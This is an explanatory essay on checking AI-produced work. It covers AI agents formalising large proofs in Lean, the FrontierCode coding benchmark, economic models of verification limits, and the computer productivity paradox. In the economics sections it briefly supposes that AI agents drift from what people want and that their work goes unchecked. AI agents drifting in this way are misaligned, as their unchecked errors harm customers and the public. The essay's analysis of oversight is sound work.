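Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much checking this can save. It states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles a year to repair, partly with Richard Taylor's help. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of AI agents wrote a complete Lean version of the argument in 11 days in August 2026. The Lean version has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Humans guided the mathematics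 only with occasional short instructions about what to do next.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a £1 million grant to spend five years formalising Fermat's Last Theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard reports that he compiled the code and it checks out. Compiling it on a machine with 96 processor cores took nearly twenty times as long as compiling Lean's whole mathematics library. Buzzard expects automatic formalisation to make refereeing far less painful and to reveal incomplete arguments in the existing literature.

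Machine checking of large proofs has already begun in group theory. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 100 mathematicians proved it over decades, in some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, put the whole proof into Lean in 24 days, in 43.1 million lines. They found many small errors in the published work and 34 noteworthy departures from it. The most serious concerned a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, proves that theorem another way. The machine check was faster and stricter than the human one.

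Most of the cost is now in translating a proof into Lean. The Fermat project used about six billion tokens (the word fragments that a model writes), and Buzzard wonders whether it cost more than the five-year grant. Smaller projects are much cheaper. Anthropic's researchers needed three days and three personal subscriptions to formalise the well-known theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

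People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2023), a member posted a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that depended on an instruction, supposedly hidden somewhere in 500 files of code, that made every power equal to 1. The equation then becomes 1 + 1 = 1, which is false, so the "theorem" follows. The kernel would accept the proof because it is valid for the altered meaning of a power. Anthropic guarded against this problem by using a program to compare its statement of the theorem with the one in Lean's standard library.

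That comparison was easy because Fermat's theorem is one short line about ordinary numbers. To confirm the statement of the classification, someone has to check the definitions of 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. This is far less work than reading 43 million lines, but it needs an expert.

The checker can have faults too. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed that a bug let Lean accept a nonsensical proof a few lines long. Lean's logical definition of a text function gave one answer and its compiled code gave another, which produced a contradiction from which any statement could be proved. The bug was outside the kernel, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days. A reader could also have caught the false proof by having Lean list the axioms it used, because the list included an extra one that assumes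 the compiler is correct. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard axioms, not this extra one, and has no unproved gaps.

### FrontierCode and ordinary software

Some software already gets fast formal checks. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that automatic solvers run a billion times a day in the security controls of Amazon's S3 storage service. The solvers are this fast because they handle only questions that fit a simple logical language. Most requests to programmers don't fit such a language. Someone who asks for a faster search page also wants the change to suit the rest of the program and be easy to maintain, but rarely writes this down.

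*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tries to measure how well AI meets such expectations. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects set the original benchmark's tasks from their own projects and defined what would make a change fit to merge into the project. A submitted change earns points on a weighted list of criteria, but scores zero if it fails any criterion the maintainers consider blocking.

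At the launch of version 2.0 in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had each scored about ten points higher on version 1.1. Version 2.0 has stricter criteria and larger tasks, whose model solutions change 89% more lines of code on average.

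These scores set a lower limit on the share of acceptable changes. No change can score more than 100%, so an average of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's changes cleared every blocking criterion. If those changes averaged 80% of the points, the share would be 61%. A maintainer could therefore merge about half of the best model's changes, or somewhat more. The scores are not merge rates, which Cognition reports separately for version 1.1, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

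The maintainer still has to find out which changes those are. Tests would catch some of the bad ones, but Cognition attributes much of the remaining difficulty to models that misjudge what the user wants or break constraints that nobody stated. A test or a formal proof can cover such a constraint only after someone writes it down. The maintainers who built the first version of FrontierCode spent more than 40 hours on each task, including the time they took to write down what they would accept.

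## What happens if an economy can produce more than it can check?

If AI tools produce more work than people can check, firms have to leave some of it unused or rely on it unchecked. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this choice for a whole economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the thinking people do for a living. The paper predicts that AI will produce so much that growth will depend on how much of its work people can verify, and that many firms will skip the check. These predictions rest on the model's assumptions, as the paper has no new data.

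### Two costs and four kinds of task

Each task in the model has two costs. One is the cost of giving it to an AI agent:

cost to automate = task complexity ÷ (computing power × knowledge)

A task is complex if getting it right requires measuring many things, as planning a business strategy does. Knowledge includes public science and firms' private records. Doubling either computing power or knowledge halves the cost of automating every task.

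The other is the cost of finding out whether the agent got it right:

cost to verify = expert's wage × delay before the truth shows ÷ expert's experience

A result can take a few milliseconds to appear, as when a computer rejects a coding error, or years, as with an investment in a new company. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often foresee a result without waiting for it. Catalini and colleagues count the whole period in which an expert remains answerable for a hidden mistake, as well as the minutes spent reading a draft. This probably overstates the cost when one expert can wait for many results at once, as an investor with thirty start-ups does.

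A firm gives a task to an agent if that costs less than a worker's wage. It checks the result only if checking costs no more than its verification budget, the most it is willing to spend to make sure the work is right. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check.

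The table shows ten tasks with invented costs. A worker would charge $100 for any of them, and the firm will spend at most $40 on a check.

| Task | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting receipts | $2 | $5 | Safe Industrial Zone |
| Fixing a bug that a test can confirm | $5 | $2 | Safe Industrial Zone |
| Translating a product description | $1 | $10 | Safe Industrial Zone |
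| Drafting a standard contract | $5 | $25 | Safe Industrial Zone |
| Writing a program too long to read in full | $20 | $300 | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Planning a young worker's pension | $8 | $500 | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Writing a ten-year business strategy | $10 | $900 | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Repairing a leaking pipe | $500 | $5 | Human Artisan Zone |
| Cutting hair | $400 | $1 | Human Artisan Zone |
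| Choosing an heir to run a family firm | $2,000 | $1,500 | Pure Tacit Zone |

Tasks differ in how much they cost to automate and how much they cost to check. Sorting receipts is cheap to automate and to check. An agent can write a ten-year strategy just as cheaply, but nobody can afford to find out whether the strategy is good. Anyone can tell whether a pipe still leaks, but agents can't yet repair it for less than a plumber. Choosing an heir is expensive both to automate and to check.

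Agents can do seven of the ten tasks for less than a worker, and the firm can afford to check six. Only four tasks meet both conditions, so the verifiable share is 40%. The measurability gap is seven minus six, or one task in ten, although agents can cheaply do three tasks that nobody will check. The gap is smaller because the six checkable tasks include the plumbing and the haircut, which agents can't do. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the risk comes from the tasks that agents do unchecked.

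If computing power rises tenfold and every cost to automate falls to a tenth, agents can repair the pipe for $50 and cut hair for $40, and the verifiable share rises to 60%. If computing power rises a hundredfold, agents can also choose the heir for $20, but nobody can afford to check that choice, so the share stays at 60%. In this model, extra computing power never lowers the verifiable share. The share falls only if checking becomes more expensive or firms are willing to spend less on it.

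### Why firms may use unchecked work

A firm that can't afford a check may still use the agent, because the agent is cheap and the firm may not have to pay for the agent's mistakes. Huang and colleagues describe the same conflict between a worker and an employer, but here it is between the firm and everyone else. Suppose an unchecked program does $10,000 of harm on average, and a $2,000 check would prevent it. If courts, insurers and lost customers cost the firm only $1,000 of that, it saves money by skipping the check, and customers, other firms or the public bear the other $9,000.

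Catalini and colleagues add that checking produces tools and safety knowledge that competitors can use without paying, so each firm has a reason to leave the checking to others. The harm from bad work can also stay hidden until the results are known, so a bad ten-year strategy may look successful for years.

They measure the resulting harm as

harm = misaligned share × unchecked share × agents' work

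where the misaligned share is how far agents have drifted from what people want. In the example, three of the seven tasks that agents do go unchecked. If agents were 10% misaligned, about 4% of their work would be harmful. Catalini and colleagues treat this as a drain on investment and warn of a "Hollow Economy", where measured activity is high but much of it is worthless.

One of their examples is Zillow, an American property company whose pricing algorithm overvalued houses in 2021. Zillow was buying those houses, so it bore much of the loss itself. The case shows that an error can stay hidden from the firm that makes it, which is a different problem from a firm passing harm on to others.

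Stricter liability would raise the verification budget. If the firm in the example were willing to spend $350 on a check, it could check the long program, and the verifiable share would rise from 40% to 50%.

### Who will learn to check?

Catalini and colleagues expect checking to become more expensive because experts learn by doing the routine work that agents now take over. They call this the Missing Junior Loop. In the simpler version of their model,

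yearly change in experience = time spent on routine work + time spent on practice − experience lost

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people spend half their time on routine work, do no separate practice and lose 10% of their experience each year. Their experience settles at 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. If agents leave people with a fifth of their time on routine work, it settles at 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2. At the same wage, every check then costs 2.5 times as much. Checking the contract in the table would cost $62.50, which is above the firm's budget, and the verifiable share would fall to 30%. People could prevent this by spending the freed time practising on simulated cases.

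Two of the model's assumptions make this result less secure. The first is that time spent checking adds nothing to experience, although a reviewer surely learns something from other people's mistakes. The second is that the wage is fixed. Elsewhere, Catalini and colleagues let experts' pay rise faster than their experience, which makes the most experienced people the most expensive checkers. Taken literally, that version reverses the result, because a less experienced workforce would check more cheaply.

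The main evidence they cite for the Missing Junior Loop is a 2025 finding by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to others after late 2022. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) puts the gap at 19%. AI may not be the only cause, since many of the exposed jobs are also easy to do from home. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) cites an analysis of hiring in which the effect of AI shrank sharply once the researchers accounted for remote work.

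Fewer junior jobs today would not reduce the number of senior checkers until the people who missed out would have become senior. In Gan's illustration, 3.3% of senior people leave each year, and the number takes about two decades from that point to fall halfway to its eventual level. So the data can't yet show whether Catalini and colleagues are right. Gan's test for an effect on young workers found none, but it left out hiring and people who never entered an occupation.

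Training could suffer even if the number of junior jobs didn't fall. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which juniors learn from the expert they work beside. If the best experts replace their juniors with machines, the juniors go to weaker mentors and later become weaker mentors themselves. Output rises at once, but later growth can slow. If AI instead lets the best experts supervise more work and so take on more juniors, growth speeds up.

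In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo examine whether experts will still want juniors. Juniors have traditionally done menial work in exchange for training, and AI makes that work less valuable. But AI can also make trained people more productive, and so more worth training. Rayo calls this "a race between the two" (Kellogg Insight, 2026). The paper finds that careers are guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI if a fully trained person produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If that novice produces 10 units a week, the guarantee holds when a trained person produces 30, but not 20.

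Experienced checkers can also lose skill when they stop practising. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopies at hospitals that introduced AI detection. After the introduction, doctors working without AI found adenomas, bowel growths that can turn cancerous, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so differences between patients may explain part of the fall.

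In a numerical illustration, Gan and Gan compare two organisations that each choose how much to spend on keeping their staff's checking skills. One has a better automatic checker and catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, against 86.8% for the other. Because the better checker makes human skill less valuable day to day, that organisation stops routine practice. When the automatic checkers first fail, it catches only 21.5% of errors, against 75% for the other. The model assumes that managers at both organisations foresee the loss of skill and accept it to save money.

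Some regulators already require people to practise. American airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. Licensed reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter and pass an annual test. A similar rule for people who check AI output would take up working time, but it would address the Missing Junior Loop directly.

### Does checking cap output or only reduce it?

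Catalini and colleagues write that the value AI creates will be "strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth". Their equation for measurable work, meaning work that agents could do, is

measurable work = human time + verifiable share × agents' work

With a verifiable share of 40%, doubling the agents' work doubles the second term. The share reduces what each agent adds, but it doesn't set a maximum. The next equation combines measurable work with people's capacity to steer and check:

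effective labour = (steering and checking)^(1−α) × (measurable work)^α

The exponent α is between 0 and 1. If it is 0.5, a hundredfold rise in measurable work makes effective labour ten times as large, even if steering and checking stay the same. Each extra agent adds less than the one before, but effective labour can again grow without limit.

Output would stop growing if the verifiable share fell as fast as the agents' work grew. In Catalini and colleagues' core model, with unlimited computing power, the verifiable share settles at the share of tasks that people can afford to check, which was 60% in the example. But in one passage, they say that the verifiable share will go to zero because agents' work grows without limit and human oversight doesn't.

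The loss of experience could still reduce the share of agent work that is verified. Suppose that share falls by 10% a year, in step with experience, while agents do 50% more work each year. Verified agent work still grows by 35% a year (0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35). If people's capacity to steer and check also falls by 10% a year and α is 0.5, effective labour grows by about 10% a year. So in this model, growth could continue even if no new checkers were trained, though it would be much slower.

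This is because the equation doesn't count the hours each check takes. Gan's formula does, and it can produce a real cap. Suppose automatic tests settle 20 of 100 drafts, and reviewers have time to check 40 of the other 80, so 60 drafts are checked in total. If the number of drafts doubles to 200, the tests settle 40, but the reviewers can still check only 40. The total rises to 80, but the checked share falls from 60% to 40%. If the tests could settle nothing, the number of checked drafts would never exceed the 40 that reviewers have time for.

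The supply of reviewers' time can grow, however. Gan studied the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference. Its reviewers wrote 4,764 reviews of 1,565 submissions in 2019, and 75,859 reviews of 19,474 submissions in 2026. Each paper has had about four reviews since 2021. From 2025, the organisers required every submission to have an author who would also review. Reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers rate their own confidence a little lower than in 2019, which may mean that quality has slipped. Expert roles were harder to expand. Between 2024 and 2025, according to Gan and Gan, submissions rose by 60% but the number of area chairs, who weigh up conflicting reviews, rose by only 32%.

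Catalini and colleagues' equation is also too pessimistic in giving unchecked work no value, even if the work is correct. If agents were perfectly aligned, unchecked work would do no harm in their model but would still add nothing to output. In Lijo's checking model, by contrast, a firm does best not to check a tool whose error rate is low enough, and it keeps the tool's full benefit.

### Will human checking stay slow?

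Catalini and colleagues assume that computing power can grow quickly but human checking can't. People have limited time, experience takes years to build, and some results take years to appear. These are good reasons to expect checking to lag behind, but the paper doesn't measure how fast checking improves.

Part of the assumption is true by definition. When a check becomes measurable, as when a test can show whether a program works, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as execution, the kind of work that agents do. The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would therefore count mostly as cheap execution. Human checking is then whatever nobody has yet managed to measure, so it will always look slow. It is more useful to ask how much checking still can't be measured and how quickly that amount is shrinking.

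There is also reason to think the gap between what an economy can produce and what it can check will shrink. When experts correct an agent's work, they create records that help to train the next agent. Catalini and colleagues call this the Codifier's Curse because experts help to automate their own jobs. But the same records would help to automate checks, which would lower the cost of verification.

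In the model, AI can also check AI, so a check costs the lower of the human cost and a computing cost that falls towards zero as computing power grows. On cost alone, every task would eventually become affordable to check. Catalini and colleagues avoid this conclusion by assuming that AI checkers share the blind spots of the AI they check, and that this makes agents drift from what people want much faster. They don't estimate how much faster, although their warning depends on it.

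Even if checking were cheap, people would still have to specify the work, as in the ceiling formula. Liang gives the example of a new kind of algorithm with a good set of tests. An agent can use the tests to correct its own mistakes, but people still have to decide what the algorithm should achieve. Catalini and colleagues combine steering and checking in one quantity, so part of what they attribute to slow checking may be due to slow decision-making.

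### Weak links

Catalini and colleagues call verification the "ultimate weak link". The phrase comes from models in which production needs many tasks and the weakest one holds back the rest. The economist Charles Jones, who has done much of the work on these models, argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

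How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. The equation for effective labour above has an elasticity of 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, assume a value below 1. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives Jones's figure as 0.2. With that elasticity and equal weights, the equation for effective labour would become

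effective labour = (½ × steering and checking^−4 + ½ × measurable work^−4)^(−1/4)

The table compares the two versions when people's capacity to steer and check stays the same. Effective labour starts at 1 in both.

| Growth in measurable work | Effective labour, elasticity 1 | Effective labour, elasticity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 1.19 |
| 100 times | 10 | 1.19 |
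| 1,000 times | 32 | 1.19 |

With an elasticity of 0.2, human checking caps output at 19% above the starting level. Catalini and colleagues' claim of a strict cap therefore needs a weak-link equation, but they chose an equation with an elasticity of 1 because it is easier to work with. Nobody has measured the elasticity between checking and the rest of production, so it is uncertain which column is closer to the truth.

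People can also shift their time to the weakest task. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study this in *O-Ring Automation*, using a model in which a job's quality is the product of the qualities of its tasks. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Suppose a job has ten steps and a person does each one correctly 95% of the time. The whole job is right 60% of the time (0.95^10). If a machine does nine steps with 99% reliability and the person still does the last, a check, at 95%, the figure rises to 87%. If the person uses the freed time to check more carefully and also reaches 99%, it rises to 90%.

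Gans and Goldfarb show that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. That would give people a reason to become good checkers, which would counter the Missing Junior Loop. But the success rates of the tasks multiply, so if the person lost practice and did the check correctly only 70% of the time, the whole job would come out right 64% of the time, barely better than with no machine.

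Weak links stop limiting output once machines can do them too. Suppose machines do half of an economy's tasks at no cost, and the people they replace move to the other half. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.2, output could rise to about 2.4 times its old level. Amdahl's law, which corresponds to an elasticity of zero, gives 2 times. If machines did 90% of the tasks, output could rise to about 18 times its old level, compared with 10 times under Amdahl's law. If they did all of the tasks, human time would no longer limit output.

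The dispute is therefore mainly about how long the last tasks will take to automate. Jones and Tonetti use the history of US automation as their guide. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that they expect output to be 4% higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Rapid progress in AI doesn't by itself refute these forecasts, because Jones already expects it. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) notes that he calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era.

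Bayesian Investor objects that the forecast assumes that about 2% of the remaining tasks will be automated each year, as in the past, while a general-purpose AI could take over the slowest tasks much sooner. If checking is one of those tasks, the limit that Catalini and colleagues describe would end at the same time.

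## Why did computers take so long to show up in productivity statistics?

Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on how quickly the US economy took up earlier machines, and the computer is the best-known slow case. When Solow made his remark in 1987, American firms had been buying computers for well over a decade, and productivity growth had been weak since 1973. Growth recovered around 1995, then weakened again around 2004.

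### Growth in output per hour since the 1940s

According to official figures in Stiroh's *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* (2001), output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by 2.87% a year from 1947 to 1973, 1.35% from 1973 to 1995 and 2.67% from 1995 to 2000. The faster growth lasted until about 2004. Growth averaged roughly 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3% over the following decade, according to the BLS. If output per hour had kept growing at its pre-1973 rate, it would have been about 39% higher in 1995 than it was.

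Spending on computers kept rising. *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson, 1993) estimated that the computing power delivered to the US economy had grown more than a hundredfold since 1970. *Raising the Speed Limit* (Jorgenson and Stiroh, 2000) reported that investment in computers, adjusted for price and quality, grew by about 25% a year from 1990 to 1995 and 38% a year from 1995 to 1998. By 1999 firms were spending $373 billion a year on information technology (IT), meaning computers, software and communications equipment, which was over 30% of all business investment in buildings, equipment and software.

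Oliner and Sichel (2000) say in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* that their method can't satisfactorily explain the productivity slowdown of the early 1970s. Most writers on the Solow paradox have asked the narrower question of why computers did so little to reverse the slowdown for twenty years.

### Four explanations from 1993

Brynjolfsson reviewed the research when the results looked discouraging. One study of 60 business units had found that computers added about nothing to output, and another, of US manufacturing, had estimated that an extra dollar spent on IT brought in only 80 cents. Brynjolfsson grouped the possible reasons for these results into mismeasurement, learning lags, redistribution and mismanagement.

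The mismeasurement explanation is that computers raised output in ways the statistics missed. Managers said they bought computers to improve quality, variety, speed and service, all of which official figures capture badly. A clothing factory that uses computers to offer twenty colours of shirt will look less productive than one making only one colour, even if customers value the choice. A cash machine can lower a bank's measured output because customers write fewer cheques. Brynjolfsson cites a recalculation by Martin Baily and Robert Gordon that added 2.3% a year to productivity in finance, insurance and property between 1973 and 1987. He thought mismeasurement might account for most of the paradox.

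A measurement error lowers measured growth only if it gets worse over time, and some sceptics of the mismeasurement explanation argued that the quality of service had fallen by many measures. The recovery after 1995 is further evidence against it as the main explanation, because growth picked up without any great change in how statisticians measured it. Gordon, whose figures Stiroh reports, attributes only 0.14 percentage points of a 1.33-point speed-up to changes in price measurement.

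Learning lags arise because a firm pays for a new system at once but benefits only when its staff can use it well. Many executives in one survey expected IT to take as long as five years to pay off. Brynjolfsson and others had found that IT's strongest effects on how firms were organised came after two to three years. Stiroh later found a similar pattern across industries. Those that added IT fastest in the early 1990s had faster productivity growth in the late 1990s, even after allowing for their earlier growth. Still, a delay of three to five years can't by itself explain why computers took twenty years to show up in productivity statistics.

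Redistribution means a firm gains from computers at its rivals' expense. A trader who learns of a coming frost before everyone else can make money on oranges, but the number of oranges stays the same. Firms also use computers for marketing, which may win customers from a competitor without adding to total output. Redistribution could explain weak national productivity figures, but not the studies that found no gain for the firms that bought the computers.

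The mismanagement explanation is that firms bought the wrong systems or failed to change how people worked. In a study of 138 medical-supply wholesalers, heavy users of IT tended to perform either very well or very badly, which suggested that computers help well-run firms but create confusion in badly run ones. DORA's researchers reached a similar conclusion about AI in 2025.

Brynjolfsson also warned that faster information processing can create a bottleneck at each person who has to handle the information, and that more spending won't help until firms deal with it. AI-assisted work has a similar limit. Even if computers largely spared people the work of checking, as Frey argues, people still had to read the output and decide what to do about it, and faster computers did not speed that up.

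### Electric motors and factory design

The Stanford economic historian Paul David suggested a much longer lag. In *Computer and Dynamo* (1989) and a short 1990 paper, he compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. Both are general-purpose technologies, which many industries use and must reorganise around.

New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but according to History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have seen little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats David's figures that, at the turn of the century, 3% of homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power.

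A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts that all ran at the same speed. Owners stacked the floors around the engine and placed the machines to suit its position. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor changed little, because the belts and the building stayed the same. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build factories on one level and arrange the machines in the order of the work. An owner with a sound steam-powered building had little reason to do this until the building wore out.

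Growth in US manufacturing productivity jumped after the First World War, about four decades after the first power stations. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the jump to the new factory design, which saved on buildings and equipment while raising output per worker.

By this reasoning, a firm that uses computers only to fill in the same forms faster is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. Brynjolfsson gives the example of Batterymarch, an investment firm that rebuilt its entire investment process around IT and did well. David later argued that the main explanations of the paradox are compatible, because the change to a general-purpose technology is likely to produce all of the effects they describe. The comparison with electrification makes a long delay plausible, but it doesn't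 predict the length of the delay or the size of the gain.

### Too few computers to matter

Oliner and Sichel's simpler explanation, in 1994, was that computers were too small a part of the economy's capital to raise growth by much. Many people were wondering why billions of dollars of IT had not revived productivity, but Oliner and Sichel concluded that there was no puzzle and that people had expected too much.

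Their argument uses growth accounting, the method behind the TFP formula:

contribution to output growth = income share × growth of the input

In the early 1990s the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17.5% a year, but it earned only 1.4% of all income. It therefore contributed about a quarter of a percentage point (0.014 × 17.5) of the 2.8% annual growth in output.

Nobody observes the income share of computers directly, so Oliner and Sichel work out what a computer must earn to be worth buying. In 1997 the typical net return on capital was about 4%. A personal computer lost about 30% of its value each year through depreciation and another 34% because new machines were getting cheaper. A firm that bought a $1,000 computer therefore needed it to earn about $680 a year. To get the share, they multiply this 68% rate by the value of the computers in use and divide by total income.

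| Period | Growth in output per hour | Growth in stock of computer hardware | Income share of hardware | Contribution of hardware to output growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–90 | 1.4% a year | 31.4% a year | 1.0% | 0.28 points |
| 1991–95 | 1.6% a year | 17.5% a year | 1.4% | 0.24 points |
| 1996–99 | 2.7% a year | 36.0% a year | 1.8% | 0.62 points |

Computers' contribution to growth more than doubled in the late 1990s because the stock of computers was growing faster and had become a larger part of the economy.

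In a rougher estimate from 1993, Brynjolfsson put the stock of IT at about 10% of a year's national output. A 20% annual return on that stock would have raised output by 2%. Firms had taken about thirty years to build it up, so it would have added less than 0.07 percentage points a year to growth. Any return between −20% and +40% would have changed growth by only about 0.1 points a year, so national statistics couldn't have shown whether computers were an excellent investment or a waste of money.

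Growth accounting's weakness is that it assumes computers earn their cost. Stiroh notes that if firms bought machines and never used them, the method would still credit the machines with a contribution and show lower TFP growth to compensate. Michael Kiley, an economist at the Federal Reserve, dropped the assumption that new computers cause no disruption and estimated that computers had reduced output growth by about 0.3 points a year since the mid-1970s. Oliner and Sichel think this overstates the disruption, because Kiley's model implies that the costs of training and support largely disappear after the investment boom, whereas computer systems continue to need both.

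### Making computers and using them

Computers can raise labour productivity in two ways. The factories that make them can become more efficient, which raises total factor productivity (TFP), and the firms that buy them can give their workers more equipment, which is capital deepening.

Economists can estimate how quickly computer makers are becoming more efficient from prices. If computers get much cheaper while wages and other production costs don't fall, the makers must be producing more from the same inputs. By this method, Oliner and Sichel put total factor productivity (TFP) growth in computer manufacturing at 16.3% a year in the late 1990s. The industry accounted for only 1.3% of business output, so it added about 0.2 points a year to TFP growth (0.013 × 16.3). Including the chips that went into the computers, the contribution was 0.47 points, nearly two-fifths of all TFP growth outside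 farming.

Output per hour grew 1.05 percentage points a year faster in 1996–99 than in 1991–95. Oliner and Sichel attribute 0.46 points of the increase to using IT and 0.26 to making computers and the chips in them, about two-thirds in all. Stiroh compares several studies that use a longer baseline, 1973–95, to measure the speed-up.

| Study | Speed-up in output per hour | From using IT | From making IT |
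|---|---|---|---|
| Jorgenson and Stiroh | 0.95 points | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Oliner and Sichel | 1.16 points | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| BLS | 0.91 points | 0.38 | Not estimated |

In all of these studies, the use of IT explains less than half of the speed-up. The part that came from making IT would have benefited the American economy even if buyers had earned only an ordinary return on their computers.

Robert Gordon doubted that computer buyers had gained much. At first, he attributed the whole improvement in the underlying trend of productivity growth to computer manufacturing. Revisions to the national accounts then raised the improvement to about 0.5 percentage points, of which computer manufacturing explained 0.3. Gordon also attributed half a point of the total speed-up to the economic boom, since output per hour usually rises when business is good.

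Stiroh tested this by comparing 61 industries in 1987–95 and 1995–99. Productivity growth sped up in 38 of them, whereas few would have sped up if only computer makers had improved. If the boom were responsible, the gains should have depended little on how much IT an industry used. Stiroh divided the industries into two that made IT, 26 that used it heavily and 33 others. The last column below divides each group's contribution by its share of output.

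| Industries | Share of output | Contribution to the speed-up | Average speed-up within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two IT-producing | 4% | 0.16 points | About 4 points |
| 26 IT-using | 66% | 0.66 points | About 1 point |
| 33 others | 30% | 0.08 points | About 0.3 points |

Industries that used computers heavily contributed most to the rise in productivity growth because they made up two-thirds of the economy and sped up about four times as much as other industries. This is good evidence that the boom wasn't the whole explanation. But Stiroh counts all of an industry's productivity gains, whether or not computers caused them, and some industries may have bought more computers because they expected to grow. When Stiroh left out four unusual industries in IT manufacturing and finance, the difference between heavy users and others was still large but no longer statistically significant.

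The result also seems to conflict with Jorgenson and Stiroh, who found little evidence that gains in making IT spilled over to the industries that used it. But they looked for gains in TFP, whereas Stiroh's industry figures are for labour productivity, which capital deepening can raise on its own. In 2014, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues re-examined the gains of IT-using manufacturers and reached a less favourable conclusion.

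### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) combines the lag and mismeasurement explanations. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to invest in new processes, training and business models. National accounts mostly miss these investments because they are intangible. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low while firms are making the investments and too high when firms later benefit from them.

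Suppose a firm pays its workers $10 million a year and produces $10 million of goods, with no other inputs. In year 1 it takes a tenth of the workers off production to design a better process. Recorded output falls to $9 million because the statistics don't count the new process, which is worth $1 million. In year 2 everyone returns to production, and the new process raises output to $11.5 million. By the end of that year the process is out of date, so the firm has used up its entire $1 million value.

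| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | $10m | $9m | $11.5m |
| Unrecorded output (the new process) | 0 | $1m | 0 |
| Workers | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Unrecorded input (use of the process) | 0 | 0 | $1m |
| Measured TFP | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Corrected TFP | 100 | 100 | 104.5 |

Measured total factor productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 28%, forming a rough J shape on a graph. The corrected figure stays level and then rises by 4.5%.

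Firms usually keep investing in computers year after year. Brynjolfsson noted in 1993 that firms counted software and training as costs in the year they bought them, so if this spending rose every year, the cost of each new round would hide the benefits of the last. A lag of a few years for each project could then become a much longer one for the whole economy.

After correcting for intangible investment related to computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the level of US TFP was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The correction relies on estimates of unrecorded spending, so it is less certain than the official figures.

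### The slowdown after 2004

The gap between corrected and official levels of TFP widened by about 4% in the thirteen years after 2004, so official TFP growth was about 0.3 percentage points a year too low. Annual growth in output per hour fell by about 1.5 points at the same time. If the official figures had been accurate before 2004, unmeasured investment would explain about a fifth of that fall.

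Productivity growth slowed in other countries too. In a 2022 talk also called *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson showed that it fell after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In Australia, growth in output per hour fell from 2.2% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.2% in 2005–2021.

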